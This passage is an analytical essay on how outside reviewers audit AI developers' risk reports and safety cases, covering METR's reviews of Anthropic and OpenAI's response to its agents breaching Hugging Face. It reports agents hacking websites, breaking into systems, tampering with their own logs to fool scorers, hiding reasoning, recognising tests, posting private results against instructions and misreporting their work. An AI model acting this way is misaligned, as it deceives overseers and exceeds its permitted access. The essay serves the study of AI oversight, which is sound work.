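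METR noticed a related gap. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers split Anthropic's argument into 16 claims and judged each one in three ways. Analytical rigour concerns whether the reasoning supports the claim. Adequacy of information concerns whether Anthropic explained its evidence clearly and left out anything it could easily have supplied. Agreement concerns whether METR believes the claim, based on the report or on other sources. These are five of the results:

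| Claim | Rigour | Information | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 contributes very little to catastrophic risk | Non-critical issue | Non-critical issue | Agree |
| Claim 1: unreliable at complex tasks | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
| Claim 2: cannot hide complex sabotage | Non-critical issue | Sufficient | Mostly agree |
| Claim 3: no lasting dangerous goals | Non-critical issue | Sufficient | Mostly agree |
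| Pathway 4: poisoned data adds little risk | Sufficient | Non-critical issue | Agree |

METR agreed with 14 of the 16 claims and mostly agreed with the other two. On poisoned data, it objected that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the complexity of the actions required. That complexity probably depends on Anthropic's precautions, and without any, current models might conceivably manage the sabotage.

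Its other two significant objections concerned hidden reasoning. METR thought Opus 4 might have learned to pursue an unwanted goal without writing about it, or to recognise a test without saying so. Claim 2 covers only complex tasks, and both of these might be simple. Anthropic had also pointed to trials in which auditors found problems in models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. METR did not find this convincing because the problems in those trials were broad and easy to trigger, and it was worried about rare and subtle ones.

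The scores are useful because, unlike a single pass or fail, they separate whether a claim is true from whether the report demonstrates it.

METR could make these judgements because it had the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from earlier tests and answers to its questions. It confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction in the public version, and it considered the redactions reasonable.

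METR also gave Anthropic an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions the review depended on. One was that training had not penalised the model for writing about deception or other misaligned behaviour. Anthropic first answered that any such training pressure on the model's reasoning was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The correction was important because a model that has learned to leave its plans out of its reasoning is harder to catch by reading that reasoning.

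METR tried to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but had interviewed only one by the time it published the review. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the checklist, but one interview does little to rule out errors elsewhere in the company. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the effective computing power used in training had increased from earlier models to Opus 4.

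Anthropic revised the report during the review. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the final version listed 9 and 3. Some of the final issues were new, so at least eight minor and three significant issues were removed. The report probably improved as a result, but the final review gives only the number of earlier issues and doesn't list them. METR handled this better in 2026, when it published separate reviews of the original and revised versions of Anthropic's reports.

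### When a model may notice the test

The next review covered Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026. At the time, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, required a case addressing misalignment risk for any model that could fully automate entry-level AI research. Anthropic (2026) judged that Opus 4.6 could not do this, but said ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective. It had therefore promised a sabotage report for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

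One of the main claims in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 is that the model cannot undermine the tests of its own alignment. Much of the other evidence depends on this claim, because if a model behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested, good test results are weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

Suppose a model passes 300 tests without misbehaving, which would normally be evidence for a misbehaviour rate below about 1%. If the model recognises 95% of them as tests and always behaves well when it does, only about 15 are informative, and passing those is evidence only for a rate below about 18%. Nobody knows what share of tests a model recognises, so it is difficult to correct for this problem.

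METR (2026) reviewed the Opus 4.6 report in March. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible, but found several subclaims weak without further analysis and experiments. Its main disagreement was that the model's awareness of being tested might have compromised the alignment tests. METR also knew of some minor misaligned behaviour that the tests had missed, so it suspected there was more. It recommended investigating test awareness and hidden reasoning more deeply.

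METR was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This is reasonable evidence against obvious, frequent misbehaviour, but weaker evidence against careful sabotage inside Anthropic, which might go unnoticed. The evidence also came too late to inform the decision to release the model.

### A survey of 16 staff

In February 2026, Anthropic also published its first risk report under a new version of its policy. The report covered several threats, including the risk of AI automating research and making progress dangerously fast. Most of the company's tests of a model's ability to work independently had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so Anthropic's argument about this threat relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

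METR started its review on 6 March and published it in May. *METR's* reviewers received the survey questions and some details of how Anthropic had followed up the answers. In METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), they followed the conclusion back through these steps:

| Step | What happened |
|---|---|
| Main question | Could Opus 4.6 replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it? |
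| Lowest available answer | Unlikely, with less than a 50% chance |
| First answers | 11 people chose the lowest answer and five did not |
| Follow-up | Anthropic contacted the five; four then accepted the lowest answer and one never answered directly |
| Anthropic's summary | None of the participants believed that the model met the threshold |
| Anthropic's conclusion | The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low |

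The summary was wrong because it counted a missing answer as a no. Anthropic told METR that the fifth person "was clearly answering something different". Even if so, we don't know what that person thought about the actual question. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not answer directly.

The miscount alone makes little difference to the result. The wide range covered by the lowest answer matters much more. If all 15 people had thought the chance was 40%, they would have ticked the same box as people who thought it was 1%. The survey could therefore support the claim that most respondents thought replacement unlikely, but not that the risk was very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "less than 1%", or letting people enter any percentage.

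The follow-up could also have introduced a bias, because Anthropic contacted only respondents whose answers implied more risk. Anthropic reported that the five had either considered an easier or different threshold, or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. If a fifth of all respondents had misread the question, about two of the 11 people who gave the lowest answer would have misread it too. Following up with everyone would have corrected errors in both directions.

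METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five. But METR received only summaries of the conversations, so it could not trace this link to the raw data even with its private access.

The wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. Anthropic began the survey by explaining that it would use the results as a main input for ruling the threshold "out or in". The main question, set out in a table, was about abilities that "we don't expect to see". METR considered these issues minor. Based on its own experiments with software developers, it was more concerned that people are poor judges of how AI affects their work. It especially doubted that employees could judge the best possible performance of a model they had used only briefly.

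Even a perfect survey would have left two gaps in the argument. First, AI could greatly accelerate research without fully replacing researchers, for instance by writing the code, running the experiments and analysing the results while humans chose the direction. Second, Anthropic used AI research as an early indicator for other fields, such as weapons development, without explicitly arguing that AI research would become dangerous first. METR thought it probably would, but wanted evidence.

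METR still accepted the conclusion because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months with no credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research, and METR's own tests also suggested that it could not. According to METR (2026), it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the original report's evidence alone. Anthropic privately supplied further evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes, which helped but was not enough on its own.

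A reader who looked only for critical issues could miss METR's finding that the report's evidence was inadequate. METR defined a critical issue as one serious enough to affect its view of the main conclusion, and it found none because evidence from elsewhere supported that conclusion. Without that outside evidence, METR would probably have requested much more information and might have rated some of the same problems as critical.

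A traceable record of a survey like this would include the exact question and options, each person's first answer, any later answer and the reason for the change, and how long each person had used the model. Anthropic could publish this record without names. Outsiders could then recount the answers, as readers can recalculate the results in SMIRK's safety case.

METR expected Anthropic to correct the summary and to mention that the survey had assumed only "modest" improvements to the tools. METR wrote one review of the original report and another that accounted for these expected changes. Publishing both was good practice because it let readers see the error and the correction.

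### What reviewers may examine and publish

Anthropic could have blocked METR's May review. METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic checked the review before publication, mainly for sensitive information. Anthropic approved it without removing anything. METR was free to say publicly that it was reviewing the report while it did so, so people might have noticed if no review had appeared. Reviews that a company cannot suppress would still be better for readers, and METR wants future checks to cover only redactions.

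Anthropic's current rules are better on this point. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, a formal outside reviewer must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish anything, including concerns about Anthropic's conduct. The reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic. The people conducting the review and their managers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationships with anyone there.

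The review schedule may be too tight. Anthropic will ask each reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving the report. METR's review of just one section, on automated research, took 52 days from its official start to the versions METR sent Anthropic on 27 April.

By May, the review also no longer covered Anthropic's most capable model. Anthropic had published a separate risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview in April, and METR said its conclusions about Opus 4.6 did not apply to that model. Outside reviews will continue to have this problem as long as companies build models faster than anyone can review them.

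A more basic limitation is that Anthropic, not METR, chose the threats and the structure of the argument, although METR could question the evidence and point out gaps, as it did with partial automation. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* describes a hazard that most developers leave out. A model might begin with acceptable goals and acquire harmful ones while in use, and these could then spread to other copies, perhaps through a shared memory. According to Redwood, Anthropic's Mythos report was the only company report that explicitly addressed this possibility for a particular model. METR has since written its own assessment, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers four companies.

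The policy now requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months. Each report must describe the threats, the evidence about each model, the mitigations and the remaining risk, and explain why the benefits justify that risk. It must also cover any important departure from the mitigations described in the previous report.

This does not commit Anthropic to keeping the risk below a fixed level. Earlier versions of the policy required mitigations that would make the risk acceptable, whatever other developers did. Anthropic argues that a company that paused alone could let less careful developers set the pace. The new version therefore separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. If Anthropic's decision to proceed depends heavily on the argument that others pose similar risks, the report must be approved by its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust,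 a body of independent trustees that helps choose the board. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic's published safety goals are also not hard commitments, although the company says that missing them would reflect poorly on it.

Outside review is required only if a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research and Anthropic has redacted so much that a public reader could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. This threshold is much higher than replacing an entry-level researcher, the subject of the February survey.

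The first condition is awkward because Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. In May, METR had found Anthropic's evidence on a closely related question inadequate. If Anthropic wrongly concludes that a model falls short, the rule requires no outside review that might find the mistake. Since April 2026, a review can also take place if the trust requests one.

### The August 2026 report

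Anthropic published its second regular risk report, a 186-page document covering events up to 15 July, on 14 August 2026. It raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from very low to low. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the rating for automated research stayed at low, but with less confidence, because the most capable models had outgrown the best tests.

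The report covers an unreleased model, Model 2, that Anthropic planned to use only internally. The commentator thezvi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Such scores are easier to track across reports than a box marked "less than 50%", as long as Anthropic scores every model the same way.

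The new argument about misalignment is more formal than the pilot's. Anthropic breaks the risk into types of misalignment, and for each type it considers three factors:

expected harm = probability × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that mitigations fail to prevent

As thezvi points out, this is true by definition, and the difficulty is in measuring the factors. One mistaken assumption could also affect several of them at once. If the probability is 1% and mitigations would miss 10% of the harm, the expected harm is 0.1% of the harm from a full catastrophe. Both figures depend on Anthropic's first claim, that its models are unlikely to be good at secretly evading oversight. If that claim is false, the tests and the monitoring would both be unreliable. The probability might then be 20% and the share of harm missed 80%, which gives an expected harm of 16%. Even if there is only a 5% chance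 that the claim is false, the total is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 16%, or about 0.9%. That is nine times the first estimate, and almost all of it comes from the case where the claim is false.

These numbers are invented, but Anthropic acknowledges that if the first claim failed, many of its other claims would fail too. It also says that its claims together would support a "very low" rating, but that it chose "low" because of its greater uncertainty. That seems prudent, since METR doubted a similar claim in the pilot.

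The list of pathways has shrunk from nine to eight since the pilot, and leaks are no longer on it. Anthropic had described leaks as the least well-mitigated pathway and the one most likely to cause a significant incident. It could reasonably drop them from a report about catastrophes, because it thought they would contribute little to one. But an auditor should check that someone at the company still tracks them, or they could become what Maynard calls an orphan risk.

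thezvi also doubts that dealing with eight listed pathways shows that Anthropic could deal with an unlisted one. The eight would be a fair sample only if Anthropic had not designed its safeguards with them in mind.

The report's disclosures give some evidence about unlisted problems. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for eleven months. The 133 million figure counts all the exchanges with contractors, and most may have been harmless. But Anthropic had been relying on a mitigation that was not working for this group, so it downgraded its February verdict on the risk.

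METR had not reviewed the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons. Even if it had, it might have missed the gap, because a description of a filter does not show whether the filter is on. To check that, a reviewer would have needed the filter's logs for each group of users, or permission to send a test request through every route to the model. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the problem, and the policy's rule on reporting departures from earlier mitigations encourages such disclosures.

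Another case weakens the claim that Anthropic would notice if its models misbehaved. During one evaluation, a model had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents it hacked real websites. According to thezvi, Anthropic discovered this only when events at OpenAI prompted a large review of past records. The August report also discloses that training had again exposed models' written reasoning to pressure from grading, the problem METR's checklist had uncovered in 2025.

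thezvi was nevertheless moderately reassured by the report, because Anthropic had revealed many mistakes that it did not have to disclose. The report even includes a review by Claude. That review raised the concern that training might have shaped the models to do well on the alignment tests, which Anthropic had largely dismissed. It is useful to have the objection in print, but a review by Anthropic's own model is not independent.

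The August report did not require an outside review, because Anthropic did not conclude that any model had crossed the research threshold. The trust could have asked for one but had not when thezvi wrote about the report. Outsiders have criticised the published text, but they lacked the private evidence that let METR find the missing survey answer. Under the policy, Anthropic's next report is due by mid-February 2027.

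## OpenAI's safety cases for training

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not intend the breach and did not know at first that its own agents were responsible. It happened during development, a stage that OpenAI's published risk documents barely covered.

### Risk documents written for release

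OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose current version dates from April 2025, has two levels of dangerous capability. A model at either level needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, but only a model at the Critical level needs them during development too. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI concluded on 7 August that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. That was more than three weeks after the breach.

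OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists "Undermining Safeguards", which covers models that get around their developer's controls, as a research category. OpenAI was still developing tests for this risk and did not track it in the same way as cyberattacks. To be tracked, a risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. The measurability requirement leaves a serious risk without a threshold until somebody finds a way to measure it.

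The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published two months before the breach, applies to models the company has released. It covers internal models only "in some cases", where a model might get around oversight.

Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that California had the only relevant state law in effect at the time. That law requires the largest developers to regularly send the state an assessment of the risks from using their models internally, but it sets no minimum standard for the assessments and does not require the state to publish them. The article also quotes Mackenzie Arnold's view that the breach would seemingly not have been a reportable incident under the laws of California, New York or Illinois.

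### Six days with the evidence

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to investigate how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and arranged conversations with staff. The investigators stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

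This access was valuable, but OpenAI decided what it covered. Greenblatt (2026) says OpenAI set the scope as 7 to 13 July, while Wijk and colleagues give it as 26 June to 13 July. In either case, the investigators did not cover the start of the activity that led to the breach, which Forlini dates to May. OpenAI's own report covers the full two months in less depth, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The public therefore has a detailed outside account of only the end of the incident, and depends on OpenAI for how it began. Knowing how it began is more useful for preventing another incident, because staff could have intervened most easily then.

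The investigators could not read all the transcripts in the time they had, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the breach. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the investigators noticed no specific lies in the model's analysis but were not confident they would have detected any. Wijk told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was "very credulous" and often accepted the agents' own explanations.

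Spot checks can reduce this problem. If the investigators had checked 100 of the model's summaries at random and found no errors, they could have claimed with 95% confidence that it had misdescribed fewer than 3% of the 1,300 transcripts, which would still allow up to 38 errors. Accidental errors might be spread fairly evenly, but a model trying to hide something would misdescribe the few transcripts that mattered most, and a random sample could easily miss those.

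According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had already said that investigators in such a case should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, and that they should assess whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR expected this to take weeks or months. The need for such investigations goes beyond one company, since in May METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from several developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

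### Logs that an agent can alter

Some of the agents also tried to tamper with the logs of their own actions to convince a test's automated scorer that they had not cheated. An altered log can also mislead a human investigator.

If an agent can edit its log, the missing entries may be exactly the ones an investigator needs, whereas an ordinary fault loses entries more or less at random. Suppose that agents cheat in 5% of runs, and that an intact log would reveal the cheating 95% of the time. A clean log then lowers the probability that the agent cheated from 5% to about 0.3%. But if agents who cheat remove the evidence in 80% of the cases where the log would have revealed it, a clean log lowers the probability only to about 4%, so it is weak evidence that the agent didn't cheat.

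Developers can make logs more reliable by sending each entry to storage that nobody can edit afterwards. The storage has to be outside the agent's reach, and the logs have to cover every way the agent can act or communicate. Even then, they preserve only what the agent wrote, which may not be an honest account of what it was doing. An auditor could test the system by having a model try to alter its own transcript.

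Somebody also has to read the logs. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to find evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI admitted in its report that some earlier signals could have triggered a faster response. It had records that might have helped but did not use them in time, much as Uber had cameras in its test cars but seldom looked at the footage.

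### What the September guidelines ask for

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases covering the reinforcement learning stage of training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any such run on a frontier model. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability adds complexity, making it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

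The guidelines have three parts. The last column of the table suggests records that an auditor could use to check each one.

| Part | What OpenAI asks for | Records an auditor could request |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safeguards | Checks on training data and graders, secure test environments, and live monitoring | The time of each alert, the response and any pause |
| Operations | A dissent report, approval by senior leaders and a plan for pausing runs | The objections, the replies and any runs that a leader stopped |
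| Investigations of incidents | Experiments to find the cause, updates for staff and a public account afterwards | The original transcripts and the results of the experiments |

Several of the technical safeguards respond to problems that arose in July. OpenAI wants developers to keep tamper-proof transcripts from training, tests and internal use. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* mentions write-once storage as an example. OpenAI also wants developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and to set a level at which this would block a run.

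*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese journalist 卜, is the fullest press account of the operational rules. Someone from another team writes the dissent report, looking for flaws in the safety case and separately assessing the risk. The training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the research lead or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. The leaders in charge of the run are also accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews. Auditors should have enough access to verify the case's claims.

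A written reply to a named critic gives an auditor much more to examine than three signatures do. The vetoes are also useful, though all three leaders work for the same company and receive much of the same information. thezvi would extend veto rights to the board and to technical staff, so that the power is not limited to one level of management.

One strength of the alert rule is that the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, so the system does not keep running because staff are inattentive. But a person can acknowledge an alert without investigating it. Suppose one task in 10,000 involves serious misbehaviour, and a monitor catches nearly all of it but also flags 1% of harmless tasks. Staff would then see about 100 false alarms for each real one, and might get used to dismissing them. OpenAI's August procedures are stricter for likely violations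 of critical security boundaries. Help Net Security reports that staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and OpenAI was still putting them into practice when it published them. An auditor in October could have checked whether a training run had its documents, but those documents might not have made a complete safety case.

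### Reviews that can stop a model

OpenAI described its wider process on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet know how well the model will behave. As the model gains wider access, OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on controls in the surrounding system.

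OpenAI also tested its improved monitoring by replaying the July records. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the new system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay was a useful test but an easy one, because OpenAI had improved the system after studying that incident.

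A separate incident in September is better evidence. Isolation failed again, and a model in training gained limited access to the internet. This time the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days.

A review process must also be able to delay a training run or block a release. In August, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment. At about the time it published the September guidelines, it also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, its next frontier model. In a Wall Street Journal interview that thezvi quotes, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had regressed from GPT-6 Astra in two areas. It was less honest with users about what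 it had and had not done, and it would push ahead with a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

Here a reader can follow a hazard to a test result and then to a decision, which most published safety documents don't allow. This also shows that poor results on alignment tests can stop a release at OpenAI. The decision was probably not very hard, though. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier, so it still had a recent model to sell, and customers would have disliked an agent that misreported its work. OpenAI also hoped to train new models from the same base. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the normal course of business.

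A harder test would be a model that customers wanted, that competitors could already match, and that had a problem users would never notice. Auditors could also ask for the limits OpenAI set before it saw the results. Without them, auditors would find it difficult to know whether GPT-6.1 Astra failed a fixed standard or OpenAI's managers judged that the next version would be better.

Transformer reports that OpenAI also withdrew an internal model from its own staff after the model ignored an instruction to keep some results private and posted them online. OpenAI recorded other misbehaviour by the model, improved its safeguards and then put the model back into internal use. The withdrawal slowed OpenAI's own research, so it is further evidence that findings can change decisions. But the public did not learn of the posting until at least ten weeks after it happened.

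### The missing hazard analysis

OpenAI's guidelines draw on a few years of research into safety cases for frontier models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a 2026 paper by Feakins and colleagues, criticises much of this research for using the term "safety case" without the engineering that supports one. It traces the approach to two 2024 papers that the UK's AI Security Institute later built on. One, by Clymer and colleagues, focuses on a "deployment window", the period in which a developer makes a model available in a particular setting. The developer mainly has to show that the finished model will not cause a catastrophe during that period.

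The criticism applies less well to the other paper, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024). It proposes that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and it counts design and training as part of development. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that the paper briefly discusses the rest of a system's life, but they want much more detail.

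Feakins and colleagues mainly object that safety cases often lack a proper risk assessment. Researchers who propose safety cases tend to start with a catastrophe and ask whether the model could cause it. Clymer and colleagues, for example, define a catastrophe by billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues consider a model that has learned the wrong goal in some situations. If that goal is a hazard, it is one before anyone can show that it would cause a billion dollars of damage. A team that waits for a catastrophic scenario might not log the hazard while it is still easy to correct.

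To show what they want instead, they sketch a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that links each claim to its supporting argument and evidence. The main goal is that a frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". They divide this into two hazardous events. One is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims but does not. The other is that the model has capabilities useful for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each, the developer has to show, with evidence at every stage, that it controls the hazard during development, at deployment and afterwards.

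Their treatment of weapons shows how a developer might record its reasoning:

1. The model learns about dangerous weapons from its initial training data, which is too large for the developer to remove all such material.
2. The developer trains the model with human feedback to refuse harmful requests, knowing that this will not always work.
3. It reduces the remaining risk by training the model to reason about its safety rules before it answers.
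4. Training with human feedback can make a model more inclined to flatter its users, so a named person decides whether to accept that side effect.

The last step is easy to overlook, because a list of mitigations would show human feedback only as lowering a risk. Here it also creates a risk, and somebody has to take responsibility for that new risk, much as SMIRK's developers had to account for the pedestrians that their guard rejected.

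The example has weaknesses. Its evidence comes from published research rather than tests of a particular model, so it shows the form of a safety case more than the substance. Feakins and colleagues chose their two events from existing debates about AI safety. They say there are many others but do not search for them systematically. They also do not fully solve the problem of extreme harm. If a harm is unlimited, multiplying it by even a tiny probability gives an unlimited risk. They suggest reducing the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which means until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. No cost meets that test if the benefit is unlimited, so someone still has to decide where to stop.

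OpenAI's guidelines meet some of these demands. The table compares them with the guidelines as commentators and the press have described them.

| What Feakins and colleagues want | What the guidelines offer | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from the whole of development | Documents before a reinforcement learning run continues | Design and initial training, which come earlier |
| A risk assessment beneath the argument | Checks for known misbehaviour and a dissent report | A systematic method for finding unlisted hazards |
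| A person who owns the remaining risk | Accountable leaders with vetoes | How much risk they may accept |
| Monitoring for as long as the system exists | Monitoring and automatic pauses during training | One argument that continues through internal use and release |

The fourth row matters because safety decisions at one stage affect the next, which is why Feakins and colleagues object to separate safety cases for stages such as initial training. OpenAI's November reviews cover the later stages, but they could still miss a connection between stages. Suppose a team accepts some deceptive behaviour in training because the model has no internet access. When employees start using the model, it may be able to reach the internet, the company's messages and its code, in which case the reason for accepting the risk no longer holds. If a single entry records the hazard through every stage, the reviewer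 will see that the entry depends on isolation and reopen it.

The dissent report is the part of the guidelines most likely to reveal an unlisted hazard, but it depends on what one critic happens to think of. An STPA of the training process could give that person a more complete set of questions. thezvi worries about any approach that relies on listing the risks, and does not think that following all the guidelines would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. thezvi still considers them a large improvement on current practice, and suggests counting an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if the safeguards stop it or the model gives up, which would let OpenAI learn from near misses as airlines do.

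### Tracing a model's upbringing

One argument for starting a safety case early is that readers can't interpret some evidence without knowing how the developer trained the model. For example, a model's written reasoning is weaker evidence if training rewarded the model for making it look good. OpenAI's guidelines therefore recommend against giving automated graders any of the reasoning.

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally broken this rule by grading models' reasoning in some of its training. METR had uncovered the same kind of problem at Anthropic by asking questions. Suppose a developer penalises a model for taking shortcuts, and by mistake the penalty also applies to what the model writes in its reasoning. The model may learn to stop mentioning shortcuts rather than to stop taking them. Its reasoning would look better, but the share of shortcuts it does not mention might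 rise, for example from 10% to 40%.

That would make a large difference to a safety case. If a monitor catches 90% of the shortcuts a model mentions and 20% of those it does not, the same monitor would catch 83% of all shortcuts before the change and 62% afterwards. A developer that had tested the monitor on the earlier version, and did not know about the penalty, would have good evidence for the 83% figure even though it was no longer correct.

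A useful training record would therefore show which earlier version each model came from, what data and graders the developer used, which other models helped produce the data, and what each grader could see. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that OpenAI wants developers to be able to identify every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading answers, so they can undo its influence if necessary. If a model that turned out to be deceptive had graded 40,000 answers, its developer could use the record to find the models trained on those grades and test or retrain them. Without the record, the developer would have to suspect every model trained during that period.

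The same record would help investigators find the cause of an incident. OpenAI's guidelines call for experiments that remove part of the training, or repeat it in a different way, to see whether the misbehaviour changes. Investigators can remove a part only if the company knows what the parts were. After the July breach, OpenAI reported that unintended communication between agents had risen sharply during training, so the training history may well matter in that case.

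### Assessors inside the company

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) to examine its systems in more depth, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the task, they may see model versions from different points in training, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents.

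Apollo, which tests models for deception, has the assignment closest to auditing a safety case. A team of six will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, which Apollo calls subversion. thezvi quotes the four claims Apollo will assess. The table's other columns list what could support each claim and how that claim could still be wrong.

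| Claim | Evidence that could support it | How it could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not incentivise subversion | Training data and records of changes to training | A grader rewarded concealment and nobody noticed |
| Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion | New tests on released and unreleased models | The models recognised the tests |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | Transcripts and the behaviour that monitors flagged | The records are incomplete |
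| Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | Trials with models that researchers have trained to misbehave | A model can misbehave without writing about it |

The claims depend on each other. If a model can hide the reasoning behind subversion, finding no problems in tests and internal use is much less reassuring. If training rewarded the model for hiding that reasoning, the claim about detection is also in doubt. Apollo will begin with access to selected models, relevant training data, test results and monitoring systems, so it should be able to check at least some of these dependencies.

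Apollo plans to publish one report on the incentives in training and another on the other three claims, and to include the questions it could not answer. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removal affects its conclusions. These terms are better than those of METR's May review of Anthropic, which Anthropic could have blocked.

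The terms for conversations with employees are more restrictive. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then know about the gap, but if an employee were the only source for an unrecorded mistake, Apollo might be unable to publish the mistake itself.

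The other assessments are narrower. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which OpenAI acknowledges is less than METR had proposed to cover. Transluce has six weeks to examine the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training, and it may not publish results about models used only internally. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will also publish some findings.

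In September, Altman had promised to embed outside evaluators with the same access as employees. thezvi argues that these agreements fall well short of that promise because they are brief pilots, the assessors cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed have made the same objection and warn that the arrangement makes it easy to hide problems. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said he saw outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access that Altman seemed to have already promised.

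The former employees have a dispute with the company, but the published terms support their point about access. OpenAI argues that it must balance deep access against security and confidentiality, and that these are first assessments. Those reasons could justify withholding some model files or customer data. They are weaker reasons for not assessing whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which thezvi considers the most important question. To test this, an assessor could choose one training run, list the alerts that nobody answered in time, and check whether the run stopped after each one.

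## Auditing a whole AI company

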